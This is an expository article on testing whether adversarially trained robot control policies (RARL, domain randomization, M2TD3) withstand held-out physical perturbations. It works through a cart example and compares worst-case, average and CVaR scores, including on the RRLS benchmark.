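# Evaluating disturbance-robust control policies against held-out perturbations

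## What a robustness claim says and what counts as held out

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A computer runs the controller, scores the outcome, and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Robot controllers are trained mostly in a simulator, a program that computes how a body moves under given forces, because training on hardware is slow and expensive. No simulator matches the real robot and its surroundings exactly. A controller that does well in the simulator can fail on the real robot if the floor is slicker or the torso heavier than simulated, or if someone bumps into the robot.

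One family of methods tries to prevent such failures by training the controller against a learned opponent that pushes the robot off course. Researchers hope this training will also prepare the controller for conditions nobody simulated, such as slick floors or heavy torsos. This is hard to test, mostly because "conditions nobody simulated" can mean several different things.

### The Hopper

A common small example is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, part of the documentation for a library of such tasks, gives the details. The robot has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. Every 8 milliseconds the controller receives 11 numbers (the torso's height, the angles of the torso and joints, and their velocities) and returns three torques, one per hinge. The *policy* is the rule that maps these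 numbers to torques, and in the work discussed here it is a neural network.

At each step the robot earns one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, and ends early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The total reward from one episode is the *return*. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode earns about 1,000. Reaching the library's reward threshold of 3,800 requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second without a fall.

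The *seed* fixes the random numbers that training starts from, such as the network's initial weights. Different seeds can give very different policies. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) noted that only a small fraction of training runs on a two-legged relative of the Hopper lead to stable walking. They trained 50 policies per task, each with its own seed.

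### Training against an adversary

Pinto and colleagues' method, RARL, trains two policies. The *protagonist* controls the robot's joints and learns to do the task. The *disturbance adversary* receives the same state and applies extra forces at fixed places on the body, such as the Hopper's foot. At each step, the adversary receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. Both networks start out random, and training alternates between them. The algorithm freezes the adversary, runs a batch of episodes, and updates the protagonist to raise its return. After several such updates, it freezes the protagonist, runs new episodes, and updates the adversary to lower that return. Training on the Hopper ran for 500 iterations. The policies alternate because a protagonist trained against one unchanging adversary could learn to cancel only that adversary's pushes.

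A cap on the adversary's force sets the difficulty. RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning if the cap is zero, but if it is very high, the adversary can always prevent the policy from completing the task and learning becomes unstable. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark that includes two versions of RARL, caps the force on the Hopper's foot at 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram.

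The method treats an error in the model as an extra force, a premise from robust control theory, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst case. If the floor has more friction than in the simulator, the robot moves as though something were pushing back at its points of contact. A policy that withstands every force up to some size should then also withstand any change of physics that is equivalent to such a force. This is attractive partly because nobody has to list in advance every way the real robot might differ from the simulated one, which Pinto and colleagues considered infeasible.

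The usual alternative is domain randomization, in which the simulator draws physical parameters at random from chosen ranges at the start of each episode, and training maximises the average return over the draws. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied it to a robot arm pushing a puck, randomizing 95 parameters, including masses, friction and damping. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier randomized simulated images, reasoning that with enough variety the real world may look like one more variation.

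### The max-min objective

The *nominal condition* is the unperturbed simulator, with its standard masses, friction and timing, and a *perturbation* is any departure from it. Write $J(\pi, p)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $p$. "Expected" means the average over many episodes, since the starting pose varies slightly and the policy itself may act with some randomness. If $P$ is a set of perturbations, the aim of worst-case training is

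$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p \in P}\ J(\pi, p).$$

Under the max-min objective, a policy's score is its lowest return over the perturbations in $P$, and the best policy is the one with the highest score. In an invented example, one policy has returns of 3,600 under a light push and 1,200 under a hard one, while another has returns of 2,500 and 2,000. The second policy scores higher, although its average return is lower.

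In RARL, $p$ is an adversary, a rule that picks a force at every step from the current state, and $P$ is the set of all such rules that respect the cap. Other choices of $P$ fit the same formula. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020), the adversary adds its own commands to the protagonist's torque commands, up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum, rather than pushing on the body from outside.

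Alternating updates may not reach the target the formula describes, so a finished RARL policy is not guaranteed to be the best worst-case policy, even for pushes on the foot. If $P$ contains only forces, the objective also does not include mass or friction, and better optimisation would not change that. A policy could achieve the best possible worst case over $P$ and still fall on a slick floor, unless the premise about forces and modelling errors holds for that floor.

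### What a claim has to name

Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, defined robustness as a specified property of a specified system staying the same under a specified set of perturbations. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) illustrates this with bacteria. Whether bacteria are robust can't be answered without specifying the species, its surroundings, whether the property of interest is growth or movement, and which changes in temperature or nutrients count.

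A complete robustness claim about a control policy specifies the policy, the set of perturbations and the score. "RARL makes the Hopper robust" specifies none of these. A complete claim would be closer to this, with numbers that are again invented: "Policies trained against a 5-newton foot adversary earn an average return of at least 2,500 over five seeds at every torso mass between 0.8 and 1.2 times the nominal one." Anyone can check this claim and see that it doesn't cover other perturbations, such as changes in friction.

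In a robustness claim, "the policy" can mean one network or the method that produced it. A good result for one network is weak evidence that the method will do as well with another seed. For their main comparisons, Chen and colleagues train five seeds per method and run each resulting policy for 20 episodes per condition.

A perturbation needs to be described in more detail than its name gives. Chen and colleagues specify each test condition by where the change enters (sensors, actions, physics, timing and so on), which quantity it alters, how the software generates it, how large it is and how often it is redrawn. They also specify a seed for the random draws and, if the change varies over time, a schedule. These details matter because "sensor noise" can mean either an error that changes every 8 milliseconds or an offset that persists for a whole episode. Errors that change that often tend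 to cancel over many steps, while a constant offset does not.

Stability alone is a poor score, because a policy that falls over immediately under every condition has a very stable return. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* about the gap between training and test performance, which is zero for a model that performs at chance on both. Return can also be misleading because a perturbation can change the reward directly. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) point out that a slightly heavier torso changes the robot's energy use, and with it the reward, even if the robot walks just as far. They instead measured the percentage of episodes in which the Hopper covers 20 metres.

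Kirk and colleagues think it unlikely that any one method will be more robust whatever the perturbation, because the class of problems is so broad that better generalisation in some settings could mean worse generalisation in others.

### Three degrees of held out

A perturbation is *held out* if it was used neither in training nor in choosing the method's settings. People forget the second condition more easily. In adversarial training, the training return is a poor basis for choosing settings such as learning rates and force caps, because a high return may only mean that the adversary was weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their settings by mean performance on a grid of validation tasks, which for the Hopper meant scaling mass and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. They then reported results on a separate test set of eight tasks, in which some parts of the body have the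 highest friction from that range and the rest have the lowest. Policies trained only against adversaries were not trained on either set, but only the test set was held out, because the validation tasks were used to choose the settings.

Among perturbations that do meet both conditions, the distance from training varies a great deal.

The case closest to training is **a new instance of the trained kind**. For RARL, this is another adversary that pushes the same foot under the same force cap. A tester can take one from a training run with a different seed, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their torque-altering adversaries, or freeze the finished protagonist and train a new adversary against it, as Pinto and colleagues did. The test distinguishes a protagonist that can withstand pushes of that size from one that has learned to handle only one adversary.

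A perturbation is further from training when **the same quantity falls outside its training range**. Packer and colleagues built their benchmark around the distinction between values inside and outside that range. In one training regime, they drew each of the Hopper's parameters from a range around its default value at the start of every episode. In the extreme tests, they drew every parameter from the intervals on either side of its training range.

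| Hopper parameter | Default | Training range | Test values outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power (multiplier) | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 and 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 and 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 and 1.1–1.4 |

PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no special provision for robustness, succeeded in 85.5% of episodes when it was trained and tested on the default Hopper. When it was trained and tested on the training range, so that the test used new draws from familiar intervals, it succeeded in 39.7%. Its extrapolation score was 10.4%, which is a geometric mean over three set-ups: training at the default and testing inside the range, training at the default and testing outside it, and training inside the range and testing outside it. Because the score combines several kinds of mismatch, it is not the success rate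 at any particular setting, such as a friction of 1.3. Part of the drop from 85.5% to 39.7% probably has nothing to do with novelty, since learning to control a range of bodies is harder than learning to control one.

The test furthest from training uses **a kind of perturbation that training never included**. Chen and colleagues trained RARL policies on the Hopper with forces on the foot, then tested them with delays and sensor noise, among other perturbations. In one test the policy received observations 8 to 16 milliseconds old, and in another the simulator executed each command one control step late. An adversary that pushes the foot never gives the policy a wrong reading of the Hopper's joint angles, however well it chooses its forces, so the policy has no chance to learn how to respond to one.

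Some tests fall between these cases. Chen and colleagues also push the Hopper's torso with 60 newtons for about a tenth of a second every two seconds. The protagonist has trained against forces, but this one is twelve times the cap, acts on a different part of the body, and follows a fixed schedule instead of coming at the worst moment. Stating those differences is more useful than arguing over whether the test counts as held out.

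The label also depends on how the policy was trained, so the same test can be near for one method and far for another. Chen and colleagues trained some policies for a simulated humanoid with action delays of one to three steps, then tested them with a delay of four. For those policies, the test delay is a familiar kind of perturbation outside the training range. For a RARL policy trained without delays, even a one-step delay is a new kind of perturbation.

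Changes in mass and friction are the hardest to classify as held out or not, and they matter most because Pinto and colleagues rested their claim of better generalisation on them. They are not held out for a policy trained by domain randomization over the tested values. Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, trained their domain-randomization policies on exactly the mass and friction ranges of the validation tasks, as a deliberately strong comparison. A RARL policy has never trained with a changed mass, so a heavier torso is, taken literally, a new kind of perturbation for it. Under the premise, though, the extra mass acts like an extra force, and the test stays within the trained kind, provided that the force is no larger than the cap and that the adversary could have produced the same effect by pushing where it was allowed to push. Vinitsky and colleagues class significant changes of mass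 and friction as out of distribution for their own adversaries, because bounded additions to the torque commands can imitate only some changes of physics.

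## Theory: when resistance to forces carries over to changed physics

A system small enough to solve by hand allows an exact check of RARL's premise that an error in the model acts like an extra force. The system below has one number for its state and one for its policy, so there are formulas for the best policy against an adversary and for how well that policy performs when the physics changes.

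### A cart with one adjustable number

Suppose a motor has to hold a cart at a mark on a track. Let $x(t)$ be the cart's position relative to the mark at step $t$, $u(t)$ the policy's command, and $w(t)$ a push from outside. The cart moves according to

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + b\,u(t) + w(t), \qquad |w(t)| \le 1.$$

The motor's strength $b$ is how far one unit of command moves the cart, and its nominal value is 1. The disturbance adversary picks the push at every step, within the cap of 1. The policy is $u(t) = -k\,x(t)$, a command back towards the mark in proportion to the cart's distance from it. Training has to find the gain $k$.

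Substituting the policy into the first equation gives $x(t+1) = c\,x(t) + w(t)$ with $c = 1 - bk$. Without a push, $c$ is the fraction of the deviation that remains after one step. With one, the new deviation is at most $|c|$ times the old one plus 1, and repeating the step gives

$$|x(t)| \le |c|^t\,|x(0)| + 1 + |c| + |c|^2 + \dots + |c|^{t-1}.$$

When $|c|$ is below 1, the first term decays to zero and the sum approaches $1/(1-|c|)$. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by always pushing in the direction of $c\,x(t)$. So $1/(1-|c|)$ is the largest lasting deviation, and it serves here as the worst-case score (smaller is better). When $|c|$ is 1 or more, the pushes can accumulate without limit. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) gives the same result for continuous time, where the largest output that a capped input can cause is the integral of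 the absolute value of the system's impulse response.

At $b = 1$, a gain of 1 gives $c = 0$ and a largest deviation of 1, while a gain of 0.5 gives $c = 0.5$ and a largest deviation of 2. No policy, however complicated, can keep the largest deviation below 1, because whatever the command, the adversary can push the cart one unit further in the direction it was already going to miss. The gain $k = 1$ therefore solves the max-min problem for pushes of size up to 1, and a RARL run that worked perfectly would find it.

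Now freeze both policies and change the motor.

| Motor strength $b$ | Largest deviation, $k = 1$ | Largest deviation, $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 4/3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.8 | 5.00 | 1.11 |
| 2.0 | no limit | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | no limit | 2.00 |

For $b$ between 0.8 and 1.2, the policy with $k = 1$, which does best against the adversary, deviates by at most 1.25, while the policy with $k = 0.5$ deviates by 1.67 to 2.5. Someone who swept $b$ over only that range would correctly conclude that resistance to pushes carries over to changed physics within it. Above $b = 4/3$, the policy with $k = 0.5$ has the smaller deviation. Once $b$ exceeds 2, the policy with $k = 1$ is unstable even without an adversary, because each correction overshoots the mark by more than the previous error. At $b = 2.5$, a cart one unit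 to the right of the mark lands 1.5 units to the left, then 2.25 to the right. The policy with $k = 0.5$ remains stable up to $b = 4$.

A designer who had listed motor strengths in advance might have picked either gain, depending on the range. For a known range of $b$, the gain with the best worst case is 2 divided by the sum of the range's endpoints. For 0.8 to 1.2 this gives $k = 1$, the same gain as training on pushes, but for 1 to 3 it gives $k = 0.5$.

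### An extra force that grows with the state

The premise itself survives the example, since the cart's equation can be rearranged as

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + \big[\,w(t) + (b-1)\,u(t)\,\big].$$

This is the nominal cart with an extra force of $(b-1)\,u(t)$. Because the command is $u(t) = -k\,x(t)$, the extra force grows in proportion to the cart's distance from the mark. The adversary's force is capped at 1, so it can reproduce the effect of the wrong motor only where $|x|$ is at most $1/(|b-1|\,k)$.

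For $k = 1$ and $b = 1.2$, this limit is 5 units from the mark. Once the cart has settled, it stays within 1.25 units of the mark, so the error adds a force of at most 0.25. At $b = 2.5$, the limit is two thirds of a unit. Beyond that distance, the error adds more force than the adversary could in training. This force moves the cart further from the mark, which makes the next force larger. This feedback was absent from training because the adversary's force had the same cap at every distance from the mark.

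Even at $b = 1.2$, the deviation of 1.25 exceeds the deviation of 1 that the policy achieved in training. The outside pushes already reach the cap, and the motor error adds to them. Training on the nominal cart with a cap of 1.25 would have predicted the result exactly. A cap therefore has to leave room for model error as well as outside disturbances, and choosing that margin requires a guess about the model's error, which RARL seemed to avoid.

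Other errors fit the adversary's class of forces better or worse than a wrong motor does. A slight tilt of the track adds a constant force, which a capped adversary can imitate at every position. A one-step delay in the command, the smallest the example allows, adds the force $u(t-1) - u(t)$, which again has no fixed limit. The best gain against the force adversary, $k = 1$, fails under this delay. A cart displaced by one unit repeats the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever, and well-timed pushes can make the swings grow without bound. With $k = 0.5$, which has twice the worst-case deviation against the force adversary, the swings shrink by about 30% per step.

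On a jointed robot, where a force acts matters as well as its size. Pinto and colleagues give the Hopper's standard torso mass as 3.53 kilograms. A torso 20% heavier weighs about 7 newtons more, which exceeds the 5-newton cap on the adversary's force in RobustRLlib, and its extra inertia adds a further force that grows with acceleration. The extra weight also acts on the torso, while the adversary can push only on the foot.

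An adversary could instead change the physics directly. Pinto and colleagues mention giving it "super-powers", such as the ability to suddenly change friction or mass, although the adversaries in their experiments apply only forces. In the cart example, an adversary that could set $b$ anywhere from 1 to 3 would push training towards $k = 0.5$. Much as in domain randomization, the designer would then have to choose which parameters the adversary may change and by how much.

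### What H-infinity control adds

Control engineers had separated these two kinds of uncertainty long before RARL. The basic model in Doyle and colleagues' textbook is

$$y = (P + \Delta)\,u + n,$$

where $u$ is the input, $y$ the output and $P$ the nominal system. The term $n$ is an unknown disturbance and $\Delta$ an unknown error in the model, and the engineer assumes a set of possibilities for each. For one step of the cart, $n$ corresponds to the push $w$ and $\Delta$ to $b - 1$. Only $\Delta$ multiplies the input.

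H-infinity control, which inspired RARL, designs a controller against the worst disturbance. It measures the controller by its *gain*, the largest ratio of the size of the resulting error to the size of the disturbance, both measured over the whole run. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) describes these disturbances as worst-case perturbations with limited average power. Under this limit, an adversary can concentrate its force in one large push, which a cap on the force at each step would prevent.

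In a linear system like the cart, doubling every push doubles the deviation, so a bound on the gain holds for disturbances of any size, including those that grow with the state. The *small-gain theorem* can therefore extend the analysis from disturbances to model errors. A model error turns some signal inside the system into an extra force, and the system turns that force back into the signal. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the signal shrinks on each trip around the loop and the system stays stable. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese prove a version for linear systems in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* and note that the theorem also holds for nonlinear ones.

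In the cart, the error multiplies the command by $b - 1$, so the theorem's guarantee depends on how strongly the policy's commands react to a push. Pushes of size 1 can provoke commands as large as $k/(1-|1-k|)$, which equals 1 for both policies. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for both when $b$ is between 0 and 2. Training against the adversary halved how far pushes move the cart, but it did not widen this guaranteed range.

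For $k = 1$ the guaranteed range is the true range, but for $k = 0.5$ the true range extends to 4. Dahleh and colleagues explain that such guarantees can be too cautious because the theorem allows for every error up to a given gain, which includes far more errors than are possible when only the values of a few parameters are uncertain.

Before RARL, Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* brought these ideas into reinforcement learning by training a "disturber" alongside the controller. The paper describes model error as a disturbance that the system generates from its own output. The disturber's force is uncapped but penalized in proportion to its square. In the linear case, the disturber's best strategy is then a force proportional to the state, which is also the form of the error caused by a wrong motor strength. They trained a controller to swing up a pendulum weighing 1 kilogram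 with a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested it at 3 kilograms and 0.3. It succeeded where a standard controller failed, although the standard one had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one changed pendulum.

RARL kept the learning disturber but replaced the penalty on its forces with a cap. A cap is simple to set, but it rules out forces that keep growing with the state. RARL's policies and robots are also nonlinear, so good behaviour under a force of 5 newtons does not imply proportionate behaviour under 50.

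Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, move partway back to H-infinity control. Their adversary maximises the ratio of the controller's accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the pushes, so pushing harder helps the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster. They stress that this gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, because the ratio describes one controller facing one adversary, not the worst possible disturbance. Although the adversary applied only forces in training, the resulting controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared in eight of nine combinations of changed masses on a simulated double pendulum. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Resistance to forces can therefore carry over to changed mass, but how far depends on the task.

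### Learning to cancel one adversary

The discussion so far has assumed that the policy solves the max-min problem exactly. Training against a single learned adversary can fail to find that solution, even when the policy only has to resist forces. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary follows one fixed rule, the robot can learn which way the wind will blow in every state and lean against it. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall.

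The same mistake can occur in the cart example. Suppose the adversary always pushes with $+1$. The policy $u = -x - 1$ cancels the push and holds the cart at the mark, while the max-min policy $u = -x$ leaves it one unit away. But under $u = -x - 1$, the cart sits one unit to the left of the mark if there is no push, and two units to the left if the push reverses. Alternating training may then cycle, with the adversary switching direction and the policy learning to cancel each new push.

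If the policy commits first, the best deviation it can guarantee is 1, but if the adversary commits first to a fixed rule, the policy can cancel that rule and achieve zero. Pinto and colleagues' formulation assumes an equilibrium at which the order of play makes no difference. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium may not exist when each side is limited to a single fixed policy. In general, the players have to randomise over policies.

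The randomness in an adversary's standard learned policy doesn't solve the problem. The policy usually draws each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that if the curve is narrow, the robot can still cancel the wind, and if it is wide, the robot learns that gusts average out. Neither prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that might come from either side. They instead draw one adversary from a population at the start of each episode. In their experiments, covered later, new adversaries easily exploited policies trained against a single adversary.

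### What a max-min solution guarantees

Suppose training does find a true max-min solution $\pi^*$ for a set of perturbations $P$, and let $V$ be its worst-case return. Then

$$J(\pi^*, p) \ge V \quad \text{for every } p \in P.$$

Vinitsky and colleagues write that the bound applies "under the specified set of perturbations". It covers a change of physics only if some adversary in $P$ could have produced the same motion. For the cart with $k = 1$ and $b = 1.2$, the adversary $w = -0.2x$ produces exactly the same motion if the cart starts within 5 units of the mark and nothing else pushes it. If outside pushes of size 1 also act on the cart, the total force can exceed the cap and the bound no longer applies.

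Outside $P$, the inequality implies neither success nor failure. The cart with $k = 1$ did well at $b = 1.2$ under full pushes and failed at $b = 2.5$, and both conditions lie outside its training set.

### Robustness without an adversary

Some policies have a guarantee of this kind even though they were trained without an adversary. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* rewards a policy for the randomness (entropy) of its actions as well as for doing the task, which tends to produce policies that can do the task in several ways. A robot that has learned to push a puck to its goal by many routes may still get it there when an obstacle blocks one of them.

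Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, worked out which changes in dynamics this covers. Let $p(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, let $\tilde p$ be the changed version, and let $T$ be the episode's length. The covered set contains every $\tilde p$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t, a')}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t, a')}\, da'\, ds'\right] \le \epsilon.$$

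The left side is large when outcomes that were common in training become rare after the change. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the average over the training distribution, so an adversary may make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that $\epsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average action entropy, so this lower bound is higher for more random policies.

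The theorem's guarantee for a reward $r$, which must be positive, requires training on a more pessimistic reward, $\tfrac{1}{T}\log r$ plus the entropy of the next state. The maximum-entropy score on that reward then sets a lower limit on the score for $r$ under every change in the set. Maximum-entropy training on $r$ itself does not carry this guarantee.

The set also fits changed physics poorly. Eysenbach and Levine work through a linear system much like the cart, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in each step. The set lets an adversary shift the next state by a limited amount, but only if the adversary also increases the noise. If the noise stays the same, the left side of the condition is infinite for any shift, so the set excludes a steady push alone. A changed motor strength shifts the next state by $(b-1)u$. Because the inner integral runs over all available actions, the condition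 counts the shift from the largest command the motor accepts, even if the policy never uses it.

The theorem also requires the next state to have finite entropy. The standard simulated Hopper doesn't meet this requirement, because the same state and torques always lead to the same next state. Eysenbach and Levine caution that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to the sets of disturbances that H-infinity control uses.

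Their experiments were more favourable than these restrictions might suggest. In one, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the hole displacement that was worst for each trained policy. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

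## Average, worst-case and tail scores

A robustness test gives one return per perturbation for each policy, and most comparisons reduce these returns to a single number. The choice of summary can affect which policy looks more robust.

In an invented example, two policies are each run through five tests, with steady pushes of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 newtons on the robot. Policy A scores 5,000 under every push up to 3 newtons, but under the 4-newton push the robot falls and the score is 500. Policy B moves the robot more slowly and scores 3,800 up to 3 newtons and 3,000 at 4.

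### Scoring a list of returns

Write $J_k$ for a policy's expected return under condition $k$, with $K$ conditions in all. The mean over conditions and the worst-case return are

$$\bar J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k, \qquad J_{\min} = \min_{1 \le k \le K} J_k.$$

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, lies between the two. The tester sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $J_{(1)} \le J_{(2)} \le \dots \le J_{(K)}$, and averages the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of them:

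$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha K} J_{(i)},$$

where $\alpha K$ is a whole number. CVaR equals the minimum when $\alpha = 1/K$ and the mean when $\alpha = 1$.

The *share of nominal return retained* under condition $k$ is $J_k / J_{\text{nom}}$, where $J_{\text{nom}}$ is the same policy's return in the unperturbed simulator. If the perturbation has a size $\varepsilon$ that runs from 0 to $E$, the tester can also compute the *area under the curve* of return against size,

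$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{E}\int_0^{E} J(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

Dividing the area by $E$ gives an average return. In practice, the tester measures the return at a few perturbation sizes and joins the points with straight lines.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,100 | 3,640 |
| Minimum | 500 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 2,750 | 3,400 |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 3,875 | 3,600 |
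| Share of nominal return retained, mean | 82% | 96% |
| Area under the curve | 4,438 | 3,700 |
| Area divided by nominal return | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The mean is a sensible score for someone who can tolerate some failures and expects to meet each condition about as often as it appears in the test. A warehouse with staff to stand a fallen robot up again might prefer policy A. But the tester decides how often each condition appears. Adding two harder pushes, with A earning 500 and B earning 3,000 on each, would put B ahead on the mean as well, by 3,457 to 3,071. The area under the curve corrects for unevenly spaced push sizes, but it still depends on the largest size tested.

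The minimum suits someone who needs a floor on performance, for instance because a fall could injure a bystander. It depends on only one condition, so policy A could double its return under the other four pushes without improving its score. This is too strict if the worst condition is so unlikely that nobody would give up much performance to prepare for it. The minimum is also uninformative if no policy could cope with that condition, since all policies then score about the same. CVaR is less extreme, but the tester has to choose the fraction $\alpha$. Policy B leads when $\alpha$ is small and A leads when it is above about 62%, so the tester should fix $\alpha$ before seeing the results.

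Another way to avoid penalising policies for impossible conditions is to measure how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each condition and report the largest shortfall. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, mention training methods that minimise this shortfall, which tend to produce less cautious policies. Using it as a test score takes a lot of work, because someone has to find a near-best policy for every condition.

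A tester can also take CVaR over a set of adversaries or over single episodes instead of physical conditions, which changes what the result means. A policy might earn 4,000 in nine episodes out of ten and fall in the tenth for a return of 500, whatever the condition. Its expected return is then 3,650 in every condition, so its minimum over conditions is higher than B's, but its average over the worst tenth of episodes is 500.

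Scores relative to the nominal return can make a bad policy look robust, because it has little return to lose. For example, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) altered the observations of trained policies by increasing amounts and divided the area under the resulting curve by the unperturbed result. On a simulated spacecraft landing, a policy trained with PPO scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under three kinds of attack, so it apparently did better when attacked. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The policy was weak to begin with (its best training average was 122.5, against 273.4 for another algorithm on the same task), and small errors in its observations sometimes helped. Ratios also stop making sense when the nominal return is near zero or negative, as it can be in many tasks.

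None of these scores is an agreed standard. *Robust-Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists CVaR, worst-case and average performance as possible measures, but usually reports the return in the original environment.

### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) is a public set of simulated robots with adjustable masses and friction. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's worst-case value as its lowest expected return over a stated set of physical parameters, and estimates it using an even grid over that set. The code published by SuReLI, the research group behind the suite, uses ten values for each parameter, so three parameters give 1,000 versions of a robot. The worst-case score is the lowest return on the grid, and the average score gives every version equal weight.

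The ranges are wide. For the Hopper, friction runs from 0.1 to 3.0 around a nominal 1.0, and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.0 kilograms. Torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0 kilograms, so every Hopper in the test has a lighter torso than the nominal 3.53 kilograms. An equal-weight average over this grid is a poor measure of how the policy would do on robots close to the standard Hopper.

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five robots, with ten seeds per method and five episodes per seed on each version. TD3 is a standard algorithm trained only on the nominal robot. Domain randomization trains on draws from the test ranges. M2TD3, the method of Tanabe and colleagues, searches the same ranges during training for the parameter values that hurt the current policy most. The fourth method is RARL. The fifth, NR-MDP, trains the policy against an adversary that blends its own commands into the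 policy's. These are the returns for the Ant, a four-legged robot, and the Hopper:

| Method | Ant, worst case | Ant, average | Hopper, worst case | Hopper, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 | 2,600 | 69 | 733 |
| Domain randomization | 20 | 7,501 | 245 | 1,688 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 5,577 | 274 | 1,193 |
| RARL | 960 | 4,651 | 170 | 276 |
| NR-MDP | −745 | 4,198 | 6 | 340 |

On the Ant, domain randomization and M2TD3 behave much like policies A and B. Domain randomization's average score is 1,923 higher than M2TD3's, but its worst-case score is 2,303 lower. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The *standard error* of a difference, roughly how far the measured difference would typically be from the true one with this many seeds, is about 110 for the average and 240 for the worst case.

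The ranking on the Hopper is less clear. Domain randomization again leads on the average, by 495 (standard error about 108). M2TD3 leads by 29 in the worst case (standard error about 67), so it is unclear which method has the better worst case. The difference also matters little, because the Hopper earns about one point per step for staying upright, and a return of 274 suggests a fall within about two seconds.

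RARL's result on the Hopper poses the biggest problem for relying on the worst-case score. RARL raised the worst case from TD3's 69 to 170 but lowered the average from 733 to 276, and neither change appears to be due to chance. The Hopper became more robust by the worst-case score, yet its average return is well below what it would earn by standing still. RARL also had better worst cases but lower averages than TD3 on the two-legged Walker and on the HalfCheetah, a running robot. Zouitine and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that robust training can produce policies of little practical use.

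For comparisons across robots, they rescale each score $v$ as

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}} \rvert},$$

so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Averaged over the five robots, domain randomization scores 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average, while RARL scores 0.33 and −0.30. The rescaling hides how low the Hopper's worst-case returns are. It also magnifies noise wherever TD3 and M2TD3 are close. On a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor, their worst-case returns differ by about 7,300, and the spread between seeds of the same method is more than twice that. One unit on the rescaled axis therefore means very little for that robot, but it counts for a fifth of the final average.

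The grid tests TD3 and NR-MDP, whose adversary alters only the commands, on held-out physics. Domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on the ranges the grid covers, so their scores measure how well they handle familiar parameters. In RRLS, RARL's adversaries can either set parameters or apply forces, and the grid is closer to training when they set parameters.

Zouitine and colleagues also ran each RARL policy against the adversary it had trained with. The Hopper policy earned a return of about 1,040 against its adversary, nearly four times its average over the grid. That adversary was easier to handle than a typical grid cell, so reporting only the return against it would have overstated the policy's robustness.

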